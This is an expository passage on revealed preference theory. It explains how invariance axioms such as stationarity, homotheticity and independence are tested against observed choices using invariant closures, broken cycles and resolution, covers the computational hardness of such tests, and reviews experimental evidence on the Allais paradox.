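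### Predictions that no chain reaches

When the transformations commute, the observer can also use the theorem to find every prediction. To check whether the data predict x strictly above y, the observer adds "y at least as high as x" to the record and looks for a loop in the invariant closure of the enlarged record. If there is a loop, every invariant preference that fits the data ranks x strictly above y. If there is none, at least one such preference does not, so the data don't predict that ranking.

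Some of these predictions can't be derived by chaining the observed choices and the comparisons that invariance implies from them. The customer who made only the two choices of socks is an example. Every comparison in the invariant closure ranks socks above wine, with delivery dates one day apart, so no two of them can be chained and none compares socks and wine on the same day. Even so, a stationary customer must prefer socks today to wine today, because the opposite preference would complete the loop. Caradonna and Chambers (2023), in *A Note on Invariant Extensions of Preorders*, use an example with this structure to show that invariance and transitivity together yield more predictions than either does alone.

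An even simpler case has only one prize. Somebody prefers a bottle of wine today to the same bottle in two days. Shifting both dates equally extends this choice to other pairs of dates two days apart, and chaining those gives pairs four days apart, six days apart and so on, but never today and tomorrow. If this person ranked wine tomorrow at least as high as wine today, delaying both by a day would put wine in two days at least as high as wine tomorrow. Wine in two days would then rank at least as high as wine today, which contradicts the observed choice. A stationary person must therefore prefer wine today to wine tomorrow. Extending the observed choice alone doesn't give this result, because the argument uses the supposed ranking twice, once as it stands and once with a delay.

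If delivery can happen at any time of day, the same argument shows that today is better than half a day from now, by applying the supposed ranking four times. The argument works for any delay that fits a whole number of times into two days or a multiple of two days. It doesn't work for a delay of √2 days, because no number of such delays adds up to a multiple of two days. Some stationary preferences that fit the choice therefore favour waiting √2 days. These preferences are very strange, and assuming continuity would exclude them.

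Examples like these also contradict a corollary in the March 2025 draft of *Revealed Invariant Preference*, where Caradonna and Chambers state that every homothetic ranking, even an incomplete one, consists of exactly the comparisons shared by some collection of homothetic preferences. One counterexample is a ranking of quantities of paint that places every positive quantity below four times as much, adds the comparisons that follow by chaining, and contains no others between different quantities. It is homothetic, and it doesn't compare one litre with two. But every homothetic preference that extends it must rank two litres above one. If one litre ranked at least as high as two, then two would rank at least as high as four, so one would rank at least as high as four, which contradicts the original ranking. A parallel claim in the draft, about rankings that are invariant to adding the same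 thing to both options, fails for the same reason. The theorem for commuting transformations doesn't depend on either claim.

### Scaling a purchase up or down

With purchases, the observer can use arithmetic instead of searching for loops. On Monday, when blue cost one coin a litre and yellow two, Carla spent six coins on (4, 1). Her Tuesday bundle, (1, 4), would have cost nine coins, so the observer can't infer directly from her Monday purchase how she ranks the two. But she could have bought two-thirds of (1, 4) for six coins, so she ranks (4, 1) at least as high as two-thirds of (1, 4). If her preference is homothetic, this ranking still holds when both bundles are multiplied by the same positive number.

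For any two purchases t and s, let

rₜₛ = cost of bundle s at prices t ÷ cost of bundle t at prices t.

Bundle s ÷ rₜₛ would have cost as much as bundle t, so bundle t ranks at least as high as s ÷ rₜₛ. In the same way, bundle s ranks at least as high as a third bundle u ÷ rₛᵤ. Dividing both sides of this second comparison by rₜₛ shows that s ÷ rₜₛ ranks at least as high as u ÷ (rₜₛ × rₛᵤ), so bundle t does too. A chain of these comparisons that returns to t ends at bundle t divided by the product of all the ratios. If the product is less than 1, bundle t ranks at least as high as a larger multiple of itself, which contradicts "more is better".

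A list of purchases therefore fits a homothetic preference exactly when the product around every loop is at least 1. Varian published this test in 1983, and Caradonna and Chambers derive it from their condition on the invariant closure. Carla's purchases pass because both ratios are 9/6, so their product is 2.25.

Suppose she has ten coins on Wednesday, when both colours cost one coin a litre, and buys b litres of blue and 10 − b of yellow. This purchase would have cost 20 − b coins at Monday's prices and 10 + b at Tuesday's. Her Monday and Tuesday bundles would each cost five coins on Wednesday.

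| Loop | Product of the ratios | At least 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, Wednesday, Monday | (20 − b)/6 × 5/10 | b ≤ 8 |
| Tuesday, Wednesday, Tuesday | (10 + b)/6 × 5/10 | b ≥ 2 |

The loops through all three days don't narrow the forecast, because they require only that b is between −2 and 12. The forecast is between 2 and 8 litres of blue. This is double the earlier forecast of 1 to 4 litres with five coins, because a homothetic buyer with twice the money buys twice as much of everything.

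Also assuming that utility is concave would not narrow this range. If the products pass, the observer can find a positive number vₜ for each purchase such that vₛ ≤ vₜ × rₜₛ for every pair. The observer can then set the utility of each bundle x to the smallest value, across all purchases t, of vₜ × (cost of x at prices t ÷ cost of bundle t at prices t). This utility function rationalises the purchases, is concave, and doubles when the bundle doubles. For Carla's first two purchases, setting both numbers to 1 gives a forecast of (5, 5) for Wednesday. Raising Tuesday's number to 1.5 gives (2, 8), and raising Monday's instead gives (8, 2).

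### Adding more of one good

With quasilinearity, we use sums instead of products. Suppose yellow paint is the numeraire, so that the amount of yellow Carla would give up for more blue doesn't depend on how much yellow she has. The price of a litre of blue was half a litre of yellow on Monday and two litres on Tuesday, and it is one litre on Wednesday.

Write qₜ for this price on occasion t, yₜ for the litres of blue she bought, and v(y) for the value to her of y litres of blue, measured in yellow. On occasion t she could have changed her amount of blue from yₜ to yₛ by giving up qₜ(yₛ − yₜ) litres of yellow, or by receiving yellow if yₛ is smaller. She chose not to, so

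v(yₛ) − v(yₜ) ≤ qₜ(yₛ − yₜ).

If we add these inequalities around a loop, the left-hand sides cancel, so the right-hand sides must sum to at least zero. Donald Brown and Caterina Calsamiglia published a test of this form in 2007. Carla's first two purchases pass it, since ½ × (1 − 4) + 2 × (4 − 1) = 4.5.

| Loop | Sum | At least 0 when |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, Wednesday, Monday | ½(b − 4) + (4 − b) = (4 − b)/2 | b ≤ 4 |
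| Tuesday, Wednesday, Tuesday | 2(b − 1) + (1 − b) = b − 1 | b ≥ 1 |

The three-day loops again add nothing, so the test leaves between 1 and 4 litres of blue. Five litres, for example, fails. On Monday Carla could have bought (5, 0.5) for six coins, so she ranks (4, 1) at least as high. Adding 4.5 litres of yellow to both bundles puts (4, 5.5) at least as high as (5, 5). If she bought (5, 5) on Wednesday, she would rank it at least as high as (4, 6), which also costs ten coins. She would then rank (4, 5.5) at least as high as (4, 6), even though (4, 6) has the same amount of blue and more yellow.

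This reasoning fails for eight litres of blue, which would have cost eight coins on Monday, when Carla spent only six. The sum for the Monday loop works only if she turned down eight litres of blue with minus one litre of yellow, which no shop could have sold her. Tuesday's purchase doesn't help, because six coins would have bought at most three litres of blue that day. Perhaps Carla owns a boat that takes eight litres of blue to paint, and has little use for smaller amounts beyond the first few litres. She couldn't afford enough for the boat on Monday, but she can on Wednesday, and she may well buy eight litres. All of this is consistent with a quasilinear preference. Quasilinearity alone therefore allows any amount from 1 to 4 litres and any amount above 6.

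Concavity rules out the boat, because it implies that each further litre of blue is worth no more to her than the one before. On Monday she stopped at four litres of blue, although she still had a litre of yellow and could have given up half a litre of it for each further litre of blue. Each litre of blue beyond the fourth is therefore worth at most half a litre of yellow to her. On Wednesday she would have to give up a full litre of yellow for each litre of blue, so she buys no more than four litres of blue.

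Caradonna and Chambers derive the sum test without assuming concavity, and treat a negative sum as equivalent to a loop in the invariant closure. The two can differ when the numeraire can't fall below zero, as in the example of Carla's eight litres. This problem doesn't arise with homotheticity, because a buyer who can't afford a bundle can always afford a smaller multiple of it.

### One record, several forecasts

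The same two purchases now give very different forecasts for Wednesday, depending on the axiom.

| Assumption about Carla, besides "more is better" | Litres of blue with ten coins |
|---|---|
| a preference of any form | 0 to 10 |
| homothetic | 2 to 8 |
| quasilinear in yellow | 1 to 4, or more than 6 |
| quasilinear in yellow, concave utility | 1 to 4 |
| quasilinear in blue, concave utility | 6 to 9 |

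The last row follows from swapping the colours, which puts yellow between 1 and 4 litres and leaves the rest of the money for blue. All the narrower forecasts start from the 1 to 4 litres that Carla would buy with five coins, and differ in how she spends the other five. Under homotheticity she doubles the whole purchase, and under quasilinearity with concave utility she spends all the extra money on the numeraire.

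The forecasts in the last two rows don't overlap. Taking yellow as the numeraire implies that Carla will buy at most four litres of blue, while taking blue as the numeraire implies that she will buy at least six. Her observed purchases fit both axioms equally well, so only further evidence about her could show which forecast to trust.

The same calculation applies to an investor who makes Carla's purchases, with the two colours replaced by a payment if it rains and a payment if it stays dry. Under constant relative risk aversion, as under homotheticity, scaling two options by the same factor leaves their ranking unchanged, so the forecast is the same, a payment of between 2 and 8 coins if it rains. Under constant absolute risk aversion, adding the same sure amount to two investments leaves their ranking unchanged. Chambers, Echenique and Saito (2016), in *Testing theories of financial decision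 making*, give revealed preference tests for both kinds of risk aversion and for other models of choice under uncertainty. The test for invariance to sure amounts is again a sum around a loop, after scaling each day's prices so that a sure coin costs one. If the investor can also hold negative payments, this invariance gives a forecast of between 3.5 and 6.5 coins if it rains. The extra five coins buy 2.5 more in either weather, which shifts the earlier range of 1 to 4 up by 2.5. This forecast uses no information about how likely rain is.

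With a larger family of transformations, each observed choice implies more rankings, and eventually the data may fit no preference at all. The standard Cobb–Douglas utility function, which multiplies powers of the quantities, gives a ranking that stays the same when each good is scaled by its own factor. Carla's purchases rule out a ranking with this property. On Tuesday she ranked (1, 4) at least as high as (1.5, 3), which also cost six coins. On Monday she ranked (4, 1) at least as high as (3, 1.5), again for six coins. Multiplying blue by 3/8 and yellow by 3 in Monday's comparison puts (1.5, 3) at least as high as (1.125, 4.5). So (1, 4) would rank at least as high as (1.125, 4.5), which has more of both colours.

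Two axioms can fit the data separately but not together. Suppose Carla's preference were both homothetic and quasilinear in yellow. On Tuesday she ranked (1, 4) at least as high as (0.5, 5). Removing four litres of yellow from each and multiplying by six puts (6, 0) at least as high as (3, 6). On Monday she ranked (4, 1) at least as high as (6, 0). Multiplying that comparison by two-thirds and adding a litre of yellow to each side puts (8/3, 5/3) at least as high as (4, 1). Joining the three comparisons puts (8/3, 5/3) at least as high as (3, 6), which again has more of both colours. This loop rules out a preference that satisfies both axioms. Even without a loop, Caradonna and Chambers' theorem would not have guaranteed such a preference, because the combined transformations don't commute. Doubling a bundle and then adding a litre of yellow gives a different result from adding the litre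 first.

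## Axioms whose transformations do not commute

If an axiom's transformations commute, an observer can test the axiom by looking for a loop in the invariant closure. Otherwise, the closure can lack a loop even when no invariant preference fits the data. Caradonna and Chambers show how this happens with choices between streams of outcomes, and give a test that works for any family of transformations.

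### A fruit a day

Eva is choosing between subscriptions that deliver one fruit a day for ever. The notation (apple, figs) means an apple on the first day and a fig on every later day. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed a version of stationarity for such streams, which requires Eva's ranking of two subscriptions to stay the same when both are delayed by a day and the same fruit is delivered on the new first day. For example, if she ranks endless figs at least as high as endless grapes, she must rank (apple, figs) at least as high as (apple, grapes).

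Unlike two delays, two additions at the front don't commute. If the seller puts an apple in front of the figs and then a banana in front of the apple, Eva gets (banana, apple, figs). Adding the banana first gives (apple, banana, figs), and she may well care which fruit she eats first.

Suppose Eva makes two choices, both strict:

- (apple, figs) over (banana, grapes)
- (banana, figs) over (apple, grapes)

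If her preference is stationary, she must rank endless figs above endless grapes. Otherwise she would rank grapes at least as high as figs, and that would complete a loop:

| Comparison | Source |
|---|---|
| (apple, figs) over (banana, grapes) | observed |
| (banana, grapes) at least as high as (banana, figs) | supposed ranking, with a banana first |
| (banana, figs) over (apple, grapes) | observed |
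| (apple, grapes) at least as high as (apple, figs) | supposed ranking, with an apple first |

Her taste in first-day fruit could explain either choice alone but not both, because the apple and the banana swap places while the figs are in the option she chooses both times.

No chain leads to this prediction, because Eva's choices involve four different subscriptions and neither endless figs nor endless grapes is among them. The prediction is also not a knock-on effect of either choice, because the two subscriptions in each choice start with different fruit, so there is no common first day to remove. The customer who chose between socks and wine was in a similar position, but there the observer could conclude from the absence of a loop that some stationary preference fitted the data.

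### A contradiction without a loop

Now suppose that Eva makes two more strict choices:

- (cherry, grapes) over (dragonfruit, figs)
- (dragonfruit, grapes) over (cherry, figs)

By the same argument, she must rank endless grapes above endless figs. Her first two choices require the opposite, so no stationary preference fits all four.

The invariant closure does not reveal the problem. Every comparison in it is one of Eva's choices with the same fruits added at the front of both subscriptions. The preferred subscription always ends with an apple or a banana followed by endless figs, or with a cherry or a dragonfruit followed by endless grapes. The other subscription always ends with an apple or a banana followed by endless grapes, or with a cherry or a dragonfruit followed by endless figs. No subscription fits both descriptions, so no two comparisons can be chained, and the closure has no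 loops.

Caradonna and Chambers show that the same four choices would produce a loop if the transformations commuted. Imagine that the extra fruit comes in a bag on the first day, so that it has no order. Adding a fruit to both bags then gives these comparisons:

| Comparison | Source |
|---|---|
| apple and dragonfruit, then figs, over banana and dragonfruit, then grapes | first choice, plus a dragonfruit |
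| banana and dragonfruit, then grapes, over banana and cherry, then figs | fourth choice, plus a banana |
| banana and cherry, then figs, over apple and cherry, then grapes | second choice, plus a cherry |
| apple and cherry, then grapes, over apple and dragonfruit, then figs | third choice, plus an apple |

With daily deliveries, we can no longer chain these comparisons together. Putting a dragonfruit in front of Eva's first choice gives (dragonfruit, banana, grapes) as the worse subscription. Putting a banana in front of her fourth choice gives (banana, dragonfruit, grapes) as the better one. These would be identical as bags, but they are different subscriptions because the fruit arrives in a different order.

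### Broken cycles

To find contradictions like Eva's, the observer has to track combinations of comparisons that cannot all hold together. From here on, "grapes ≥ figs" means that Eva ranks endless grapes at least as high as endless figs, and ">" means a strict ranking.

The combinations come from what Caradonna and Chambers call broken cycles, which are loops with gaps. Eva's first two choices form a broken cycle with two gaps. Her first choice leads from (apple, figs) down to (banana, grapes). After a gap, her second choice leads from (banana, figs) down to (apple, grapes). Another gap separates (apple, grapes) from (apple, figs), where the cycle began.

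In general, a broken cycle consists of transformations ω₁, …, ωₙ and pairs of options (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). The observed choices, chained if necessary, rank ω₁(x₁) at least as high as ω₂(y₂), then ω₂(x₂) at least as high as ω₃(y₃), and so on, until ωₙ(xₙ) ranks at least as high as ω₁(y₁). Each gap runs from ωᵢ(yᵢ) to ωᵢ(xᵢ). An invariant preference with yᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every i would fill all the gaps. If any observed step is strict, no invariant preference that fits the data can have yᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every i. If every step is weak, such a preference can do so only if it is indifferent between xᵢ and yᵢ for every i.

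Each broken cycle therefore gives the observer a restriction, a set of comparisons that no admissible preference can contain in full. Both gaps in Eva's first broken cycle come from the same pair, endless grapes and endless figs, so the restriction contains only the comparison grapes ≥ figs, which her preference cannot include.

Other restrictions have several members. Suppose Eva's second choice had been (banana, kiwis) over (apple, melons). The gaps would then run from (banana, grapes) to (banana, kiwis) and from (apple, melons) to (apple, figs). Eva could not have both grapes ≥ kiwis and melons ≥ figs, so the observer would know that she has kiwis > grapes or figs > melons, or both, but could not predict either one.

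The observer can form some broken cycles without seeing any choices, because every option ranks at least as high as itself and this can count as a step. For any three options p, q and r, such a cycle gives the restriction that no preference can have p ≥ q, q ≥ r and r > p together. The list of restrictions therefore includes everything that transitivity requires.

### Collapsing two restrictions

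The observer can combine two restrictions if they contain opposite rankings of the same pair. Suppose that a preference cannot include both A and x ≥ y, and cannot include both B and y ≥ x, where A and B are other comparisons. Every preference ranks x and y, so it includes either x ≥ y, which rules out A, or y ≥ x, which rules out B. It therefore cannot include both A and B.

Caradonna and Chambers call this operation a collapse. It also works when one restriction contains ω(x) ≥ ω(y) and the other contains ω′(y) ≥ ω′(x), because under invariance both depend on how the preference ranks x and y. At least one of the two opposite rankings has to be weak, because if one restriction contains x > y and the other contains y > x, a preference can avoid both by having x and y tied.

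Suppose that Eva makes the choices involving kiwis and melons, followed by two more:

- (cherry, grapes) over (dragonfruit, kiwis)
- (dragonfruit, grapes) over (cherry, kiwis)

| Eva cannot have | Source |
|---|---|
| both grapes ≥ kiwis and melons ≥ figs | broken cycle in her first two choices |
| kiwis ≥ grapes | broken cycle in her last two choices |
| melons ≥ figs | collapse of the two restrictions above |

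The last line leaves only figs > melons, so the observer can now predict how Eva would choose between endless figs and endless melons.

Collapsing resembles chaining, except that it drops a pair of opposite rankings instead of the option that two comparisons share.

### The test and the predictions

The general procedure has three steps:

1. List the restrictions from every broken cycle.
2. Collapse every two restrictions that contain opposite rankings of the same pair, and add the results to the list.
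3. Repeat step 2 with the longer list.

For Eva's original four choices, step 1 yields two restrictions with one comparison each. Her first two choices exclude grapes ≥ figs, and her last two exclude figs ≥ grapes. Collapsing the two restrictions removes both comparisons and leaves the empty restriction. A preference violates a restriction by containing every comparison in it. The empty restriction has no comparisons, so every preference violates it, which confirms that no stationary preference fits Eva's choices.

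Caradonna and Chambers prove that an invariant preference rationalises the data exactly when the empty restriction, which indicates a contradiction, never appears on the list, however often the observer repeats step 2. They call such data strongly acyclic.

Their second theorem concerns counterfactual predictions. If the data are strongly acyclic, every invariant preference that fits them ranks x strictly above y exactly when the list contains a restriction whose only member is y ≥ x. Every such preference ranks x at least as high as y exactly when the list contains a restriction whose only member is y > x. Deriving these single-member restrictions may require restrictions with several members, as with the kiwis and melons, but the observer can read all the predictions off the single-member ones.

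Neither theorem assumes anything about the options, the data or the transformations. The transformations may apply to only some of the options, as with separability, which concerns only bundles with components in common.

Quasi-stationarity is also of this kind. It is a variant of stationarity that the economists José Luis Montiel Olea and Tomasz Strzalecki studied for people who treat the present differently from the future. If two subscriptions start with the same fruit, adding the same fruit to both as an extra second day must not change their ranking. So the ranking of endless figs and endless grapes no longer determines the ranking of (apple, figs) and (apple, grapes). Eva's first broken cycle still has two gaps, but they now count as separate comparisons. The observer learns only that she prefers figs to grapes after an apple, after a banana, or after both. Her four choices fit a quasi-stationary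 preference that favours figs after an apple or a banana and grapes after a cherry or a dragonfruit.

### The link to automated proof

The proof of these theorems relies on resolution, a rule that the computer scientist Alan Robinson published in 1965 to let machines prove theorems. It combines two statements such as "A or B" and "not A or C" into "B or C". Robinson proved that if a finite list of statements of this kind is contradictory, repeated resolution always leads to the empty statement, which has no parts left and cannot be true. A computer can therefore establish a contradiction without trying every combination of true and false.

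Caradonna and Chambers turn the observer's problem into a list of such statements. For every two options x and y, "x ≥ y" and "x > y" are each either true or false. The list then contains these conditions:

- x ≥ y or y ≥ x (completeness)
- x ≥ y exactly when y > x is false
- if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z (transitivity)
- every comparison in the data
- x ≥ y exactly when ω(x) ≥ ω(y), for every transformation ω (invariance)

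Any way of satisfying all the conditions describes an invariant preference that rationalises the data, and every such preference satisfies them all. Such a preference therefore exists exactly when the conditions can all be true together.

A restriction is also a statement of this kind. "Eva cannot have both grapes ≥ kiwis and melons ≥ figs" means "not grapes ≥ kiwis, or not melons ≥ figs". A collapse is a shortcut for a few resolutions. In Eva's case, resolving "not grapes ≥ figs" with the completeness condition "grapes ≥ figs or figs ≥ grapes" gives "figs ≥ grapes". Resolving this result with "not figs ≥ grapes" gives the empty statement. Collapsing is therefore as reliable as resolution and cannot exclude a preference that fits.

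It is harder to show that collapsing finds every contradiction. One obstacle is that the list of conditions may be infinite, since the seller can keep adding fruit. Caradonna and Chambers address this with the compactness theorem of logic, which guarantees that every contradictory list has a finite contradictory part. Any conflict between the data and an axiom therefore involves only finitely many choices and transformations.

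The other obstacle is that a proof by resolution can pass through statements that are not restrictions, such as "figs ≥ grapes" above. A later refinement of Robinson's theorem deals with this by showing that every contradictory finite list has a proof in which each resolution uses at least one statement made up entirely of negations, which is the form that restrictions take. Each condition on the list has at most two parts without a "not". Removing both from a condition that has two takes two resolutions, each with a different restriction, and together these amount to a collapse. The remaining resolutions use conditions with only one such part, and the observer can reproduce each by collapsing with a restriction from a broken cycle.

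The theorem about predictions follows from the same method. As in the commuting case, the observer tests the prediction figs > grapes by adding its opposite, "grapes ≥ figs". If this produces a contradiction, the observer repeats the proof without the added statement. The proof then ends in "not grapes ≥ figs", the restriction that the theorem requires, instead of the empty statement.

### When a test takes too long

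Caradonna and Chambers acknowledge that their condition may be difficult to check in practice. When there are infinitely many options, the observer may never finish collapsing. If the observer can list the options and transformations one by one, a systematic search will eventually find any contradiction that exists. But a search that has found no contradiction so far may still find one later.

With finitely many options, the procedure always ends, but the list can become enormous. If the data leave 20 pairs unranked, a restriction can omit each pair or include it in either direction, which allows about 3.5 billion combinations even before the observer distinguishes weak from strict rankings.

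A better algorithm can sometimes avoid such a search. Computer scientists usually regard a test as practical if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the amount of data. Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma (2012) give such a test for GARP. Its running time grows with the square of the number of purchases, so doubling the length of the record multiplies the time by about four.

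For some other tests, an algorithm like this probably doesn't exist, because the problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but a polynomial-time method for finding solutions would lead to one for every other problem whose solutions can be checked that quickly. Nobody knows such a method, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question.

Three-satisfiability, or 3-SAT, is a standard NP-complete problem. It is the problem of deciding whether a list of demands can all be met at once, where each demand requires at least one of three statements to have a specified truth value. Eva's choices can express such demands, because three choices can form a broken cycle with three different gaps, which requires at least one of three comparisons to hold. By using new first-day fruit for each demand, an observer could write any 3-SAT problem as a record of choices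 between subscriptions. A stationary preference would fit the record exactly when the problem has a solution, so testing stationarity over streams is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

*Testing for separability is hard* (Echenique, 2014) uses a similar construction for purchases. The axiom is weak separability, which requires separability only for particular groups of goods, such as food. Echenique argues that every empirical study of consumption assumes some form of separability. For example, a researcher who analyses supermarket purchases without looking at rent or savings relies on it.

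In Echenique's proof, each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of baskets that the purchases leave unranked. The buyer's ranking of the two baskets determines whether the variable is true or false. Each condition on the variables becomes a set of six purchases that form a cycle with three gaps, and the cycle closes only if all three comparisons violate the condition. The same pair of baskets can appear in many conditions, each time with different amounts of other goods, and separability requires the buyer to rank the pair the same way every time. Deciding whether purchases fit a separable preference is therefore NP-complete, even with only nine goods.

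Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2015) also prove, in *Revealed preference tests for weak separability*, that the problem is hard. Echenique explains that an earlier version of their proof required the number of goods to grow with the number of purchases, whereas most studies use only a handful of goods. Cherchye and colleagues deal with the difficulty by writing the test as an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Widely available software can often solve such problems for records of realistic size.

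Researchers have also replaced the exact test with easier ones. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) checks only whether purchases satisfy GARP overall and within each group of goods. Every separable buyer passes both checks, but some buyers who are not separable may pass too. Forecasts made this way may therefore allow too wide a range of purchases, but they never exclude one that a separable buyer could make. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) works with whole demand functions instead of a finite list of purchases. Under some conditions, weak separability then reduces to an equation about how demand responds to prices and income. The equation is easier to work with, but the observer needs to know much more about demand than a few purchases reveal.

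Theories outside consumer theory can also be hard to test. Galambos (2018), in *Descriptive Complexity and Revealed Preference Theory*, proves that it is NP-complete to check whether players' choices in a set of games fit Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own move. He also shows that the difficulty of testing a theory depends closely on how rich a logical language is needed to state its axiom in terms of observed choices. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025) studies people who trade houses without money. Its hard case is checking whether the trades fit the weak core, meaning that no group of owners could all have done better by trading only among themselves. This is also NP-complete, but the tests decided every market in the paper's data within seconds. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, which real data may not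 contain.

A test can also be easy when there are many possibilities. He and Hu (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, study people who answer the same survey several times under different constraints. The theory is that each person has an ideal set of answers. Each round leaves two possible directions in which that ideal could lie, so twenty rounds allow more than a million combinations. He and Hu prove that with ten questions, at most 440 of these combinations need checking, plus one further check for each round. Every check is an ordinary GARP test. Finding the largest part of a record that fits the theory is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

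Independence is another axiom that is practical to test. Suppose somebody has made finitely many choices between lotteries over a fixed set of prizes. The choices fit the axiom if the observer can assign each prize a utility so that every chosen lottery has at least as high an average utility as the rejected one, and a higher one where the choice was strict. These conditions are linear inequalities, so a computer can solve them quickly.

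If the inequalities have no solution, some mixture of the chosen lotteries equals the mixture of the rejected ones in the same proportions, and at least one of the choices involved is strict. The observer can start from the mixture of chosen lotteries and replace each one in turn with the lottery the person rejected. No replacement is an improvement, at least one makes the person worse off, and the last one restores the original mixture. Each of these comparisons follows from an observed choice by independence, so the invariant closure contains a loop. For independence, unlike stationarity over streams, checking for loops is therefore enough to test a finite record, even though the transformations do not commute.

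## Whether predictions from stronger axioms come true

A prediction based on an axiom can be wrong even when the recorded choices pass every test of that axiom, because the tests cover only those choices. We can work out part of what an observer gains and risks by assuming more from logic alone, but how often the extra predictions fail depends on how people actually choose.

### What an extra axiom adds

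Adding an axiom can only shrink the set of preferences that fit the data, so the observer keeps all the earlier predictions and may gain new ones. If the observer keeps adding axioms until no preference fits, at least one of the axioms is false of this person.

This can happen quickly. The earlier investor, for example, makes the same purchases as Carla, but of payments in rainy and dry weather instead of two colours of paint, and can also hold negative payments. With ten coins on Wednesday, the forecast for the rainy payment was 2 to 8 coins if scaling two options by the same factor leaves their ranking unchanged, and 3.5 to 6.5 coins if adding the same sure amount to both leaves it unchanged.

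Chambers and colleagues also give a test for both axioms together. With each day's prices again scaled so that a sure coin costs one, each purchase must cost no more at its own day's prices than at any other day's. A purchase on Wednesday that pays b coins in the rain and 10 − b in dry weather costs 5 at Wednesday's adjusted prices, (20 − b)/3 at Monday's and (10 + b)/3 at Tuesday's. The Monday cost is at least 5 only if b is at most 5, and the Tuesday cost is at least 5 only if b is at least 5. The two axioms together therefore predict that the investor will buy exactly 5 coins for either weather. If the investor instead buys 6 for rain and 4 for dry weather, the three purchases are consistent with each axiom separately but not with any preference that satisfies both.

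If the axioms are all true of a person, that person's preference is among those consistent with the axioms and the observed choices, so every prediction is correct. If the observer then adds a false axiom, the earlier predictions remain correct, but the new ones may be wrong. For example, a person who violates an invariance axiom ranks some pair of options differently after a transformation. An observer who assumes the axiom and sees this person choose from the original pair will mispredict the choice from the transformed pair, unless the first choice alone refutes the axiom.

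### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that creates this problem for independence. Most later researchers used a version with prizes in dollars.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: 1 million for certain | B: 10% chance of 5 million, 89% chance of 1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | C: 11% chance of 1 million | D: 10% chance of 5 million |

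Option A can be split into an 89% chance of 1 million and an 11% chance of 1 million. Option B has the same 89% chance of 1 million, plus a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Under independence, the observer can remove the common 89%, so someone who takes A must rank 1 million at least as high as a 10-in-11 chance of 5 million. Adding an 89% chance of nothing to both sides gives C and D. The observer therefore predicts that anyone who strictly prefers A to B will choose C over D.

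Many people who choose A then choose D over C. A 1% chance of nothing seems serious when the alternative is a certain million, while chances of 10% and 11% look much the same. An observer who has seen only the first choice cannot tell that this will happen, because choosing A fits independence. An observer who assumed only consistency and "more is better" would have made no prediction about C and D.

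### How often the prediction fails

In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". An earlier version of their dataset lists results for 83 experiments, with 9,152 pairs of answers. Of these pairs, 62% fit independence, 23% show Allais's pattern (A and D), and 15% show the reverse (B and C). Allais's pattern is significantly more common than its reverse in 38 experiments and significantly less common in 17. Independence predicts C only for people who chose A, and the prediction fails for more than 23% of them, because the 23% is a share of all participants, including those who chose B.

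The rates vary enormously with the design, as these four experiments from the dataset illustrate.

| Design | Participants | Fits independence | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hypothetical prizes of up to $5 million | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| the same prizes, with each gamble described in stages | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| hypothetical prizes of up to about $28 | 79 | 94.9% | 5.1% | 0% |
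| real prizes of up to about $23, with different chances | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

In the last experiment, the riskier option in the first choice gave a 20% chance of the top prize and a 25% chance of nothing, compared with 10% and 1% in Allais's version. Blavatskyy and colleagues find that the reverse pattern becomes more likely when these two chances are nearly equal. They also estimate that describing the options as plain probabilities, instead of in stages or as frequencies, makes Allais's pattern about 13.5 percentage points more common.

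An observer therefore can't correct the prediction by expecting everybody to switch from A to D. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) asked 2,102 people to value lotteries with 20 different combinations of probabilities. They found a small effect in the usual direction near Allais's original numbers, but a pronounced effect in the opposite direction across much of the rest of the range. Prospect theory and the other leading alternatives to expected utility, many of which economists developed to accommodate Allais's pattern, predict the usual direction throughout. An observer who replaced independence with one of these theories would predict choices correctly in Allais's original example but incorrectly in many of the others.

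### Noise or preference

Some of these violations may be slips, and the argument for this is clearest in another of Allais's examples, the common-ratio problem. In the usual version, people choose first between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair divides the chances in the first by four, so independence again requires the same ranking.

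Suppose Felix satisfies independence and prefers the $3,000 in both cases, but his judgement of every option includes a random error. The gap in expected utility between the two options is only a quarter as large in the second choice as in the first, so errors of the same size will more often make him choose the option he doesn't prefer. He might pick the safer option 80% of the time in the first choice and 60% in the second. If the errors are independent, he will switch from safe to risky 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4) and from risky to safe only 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6). A researcher who counted only these switches would conclude that Felix systematically violates independence.

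To get around this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked 900 people to value the options instead of choosing between them (*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*). They found no evidence of a systematic preference behind the effect. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that valuations are also biased under many plausible models of noise. They propose checking whether the majority choice changes from one problem to the other. Felix passes this test because he picks the safer option more than half the time in both problems. Across 143 earlier experiments, the majority choice changes in Allais's direction in 41% and in the opposite direction in 7%. In the 2024 study's data, both figures are 10%, which may reflect its wider range of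 probabilities.

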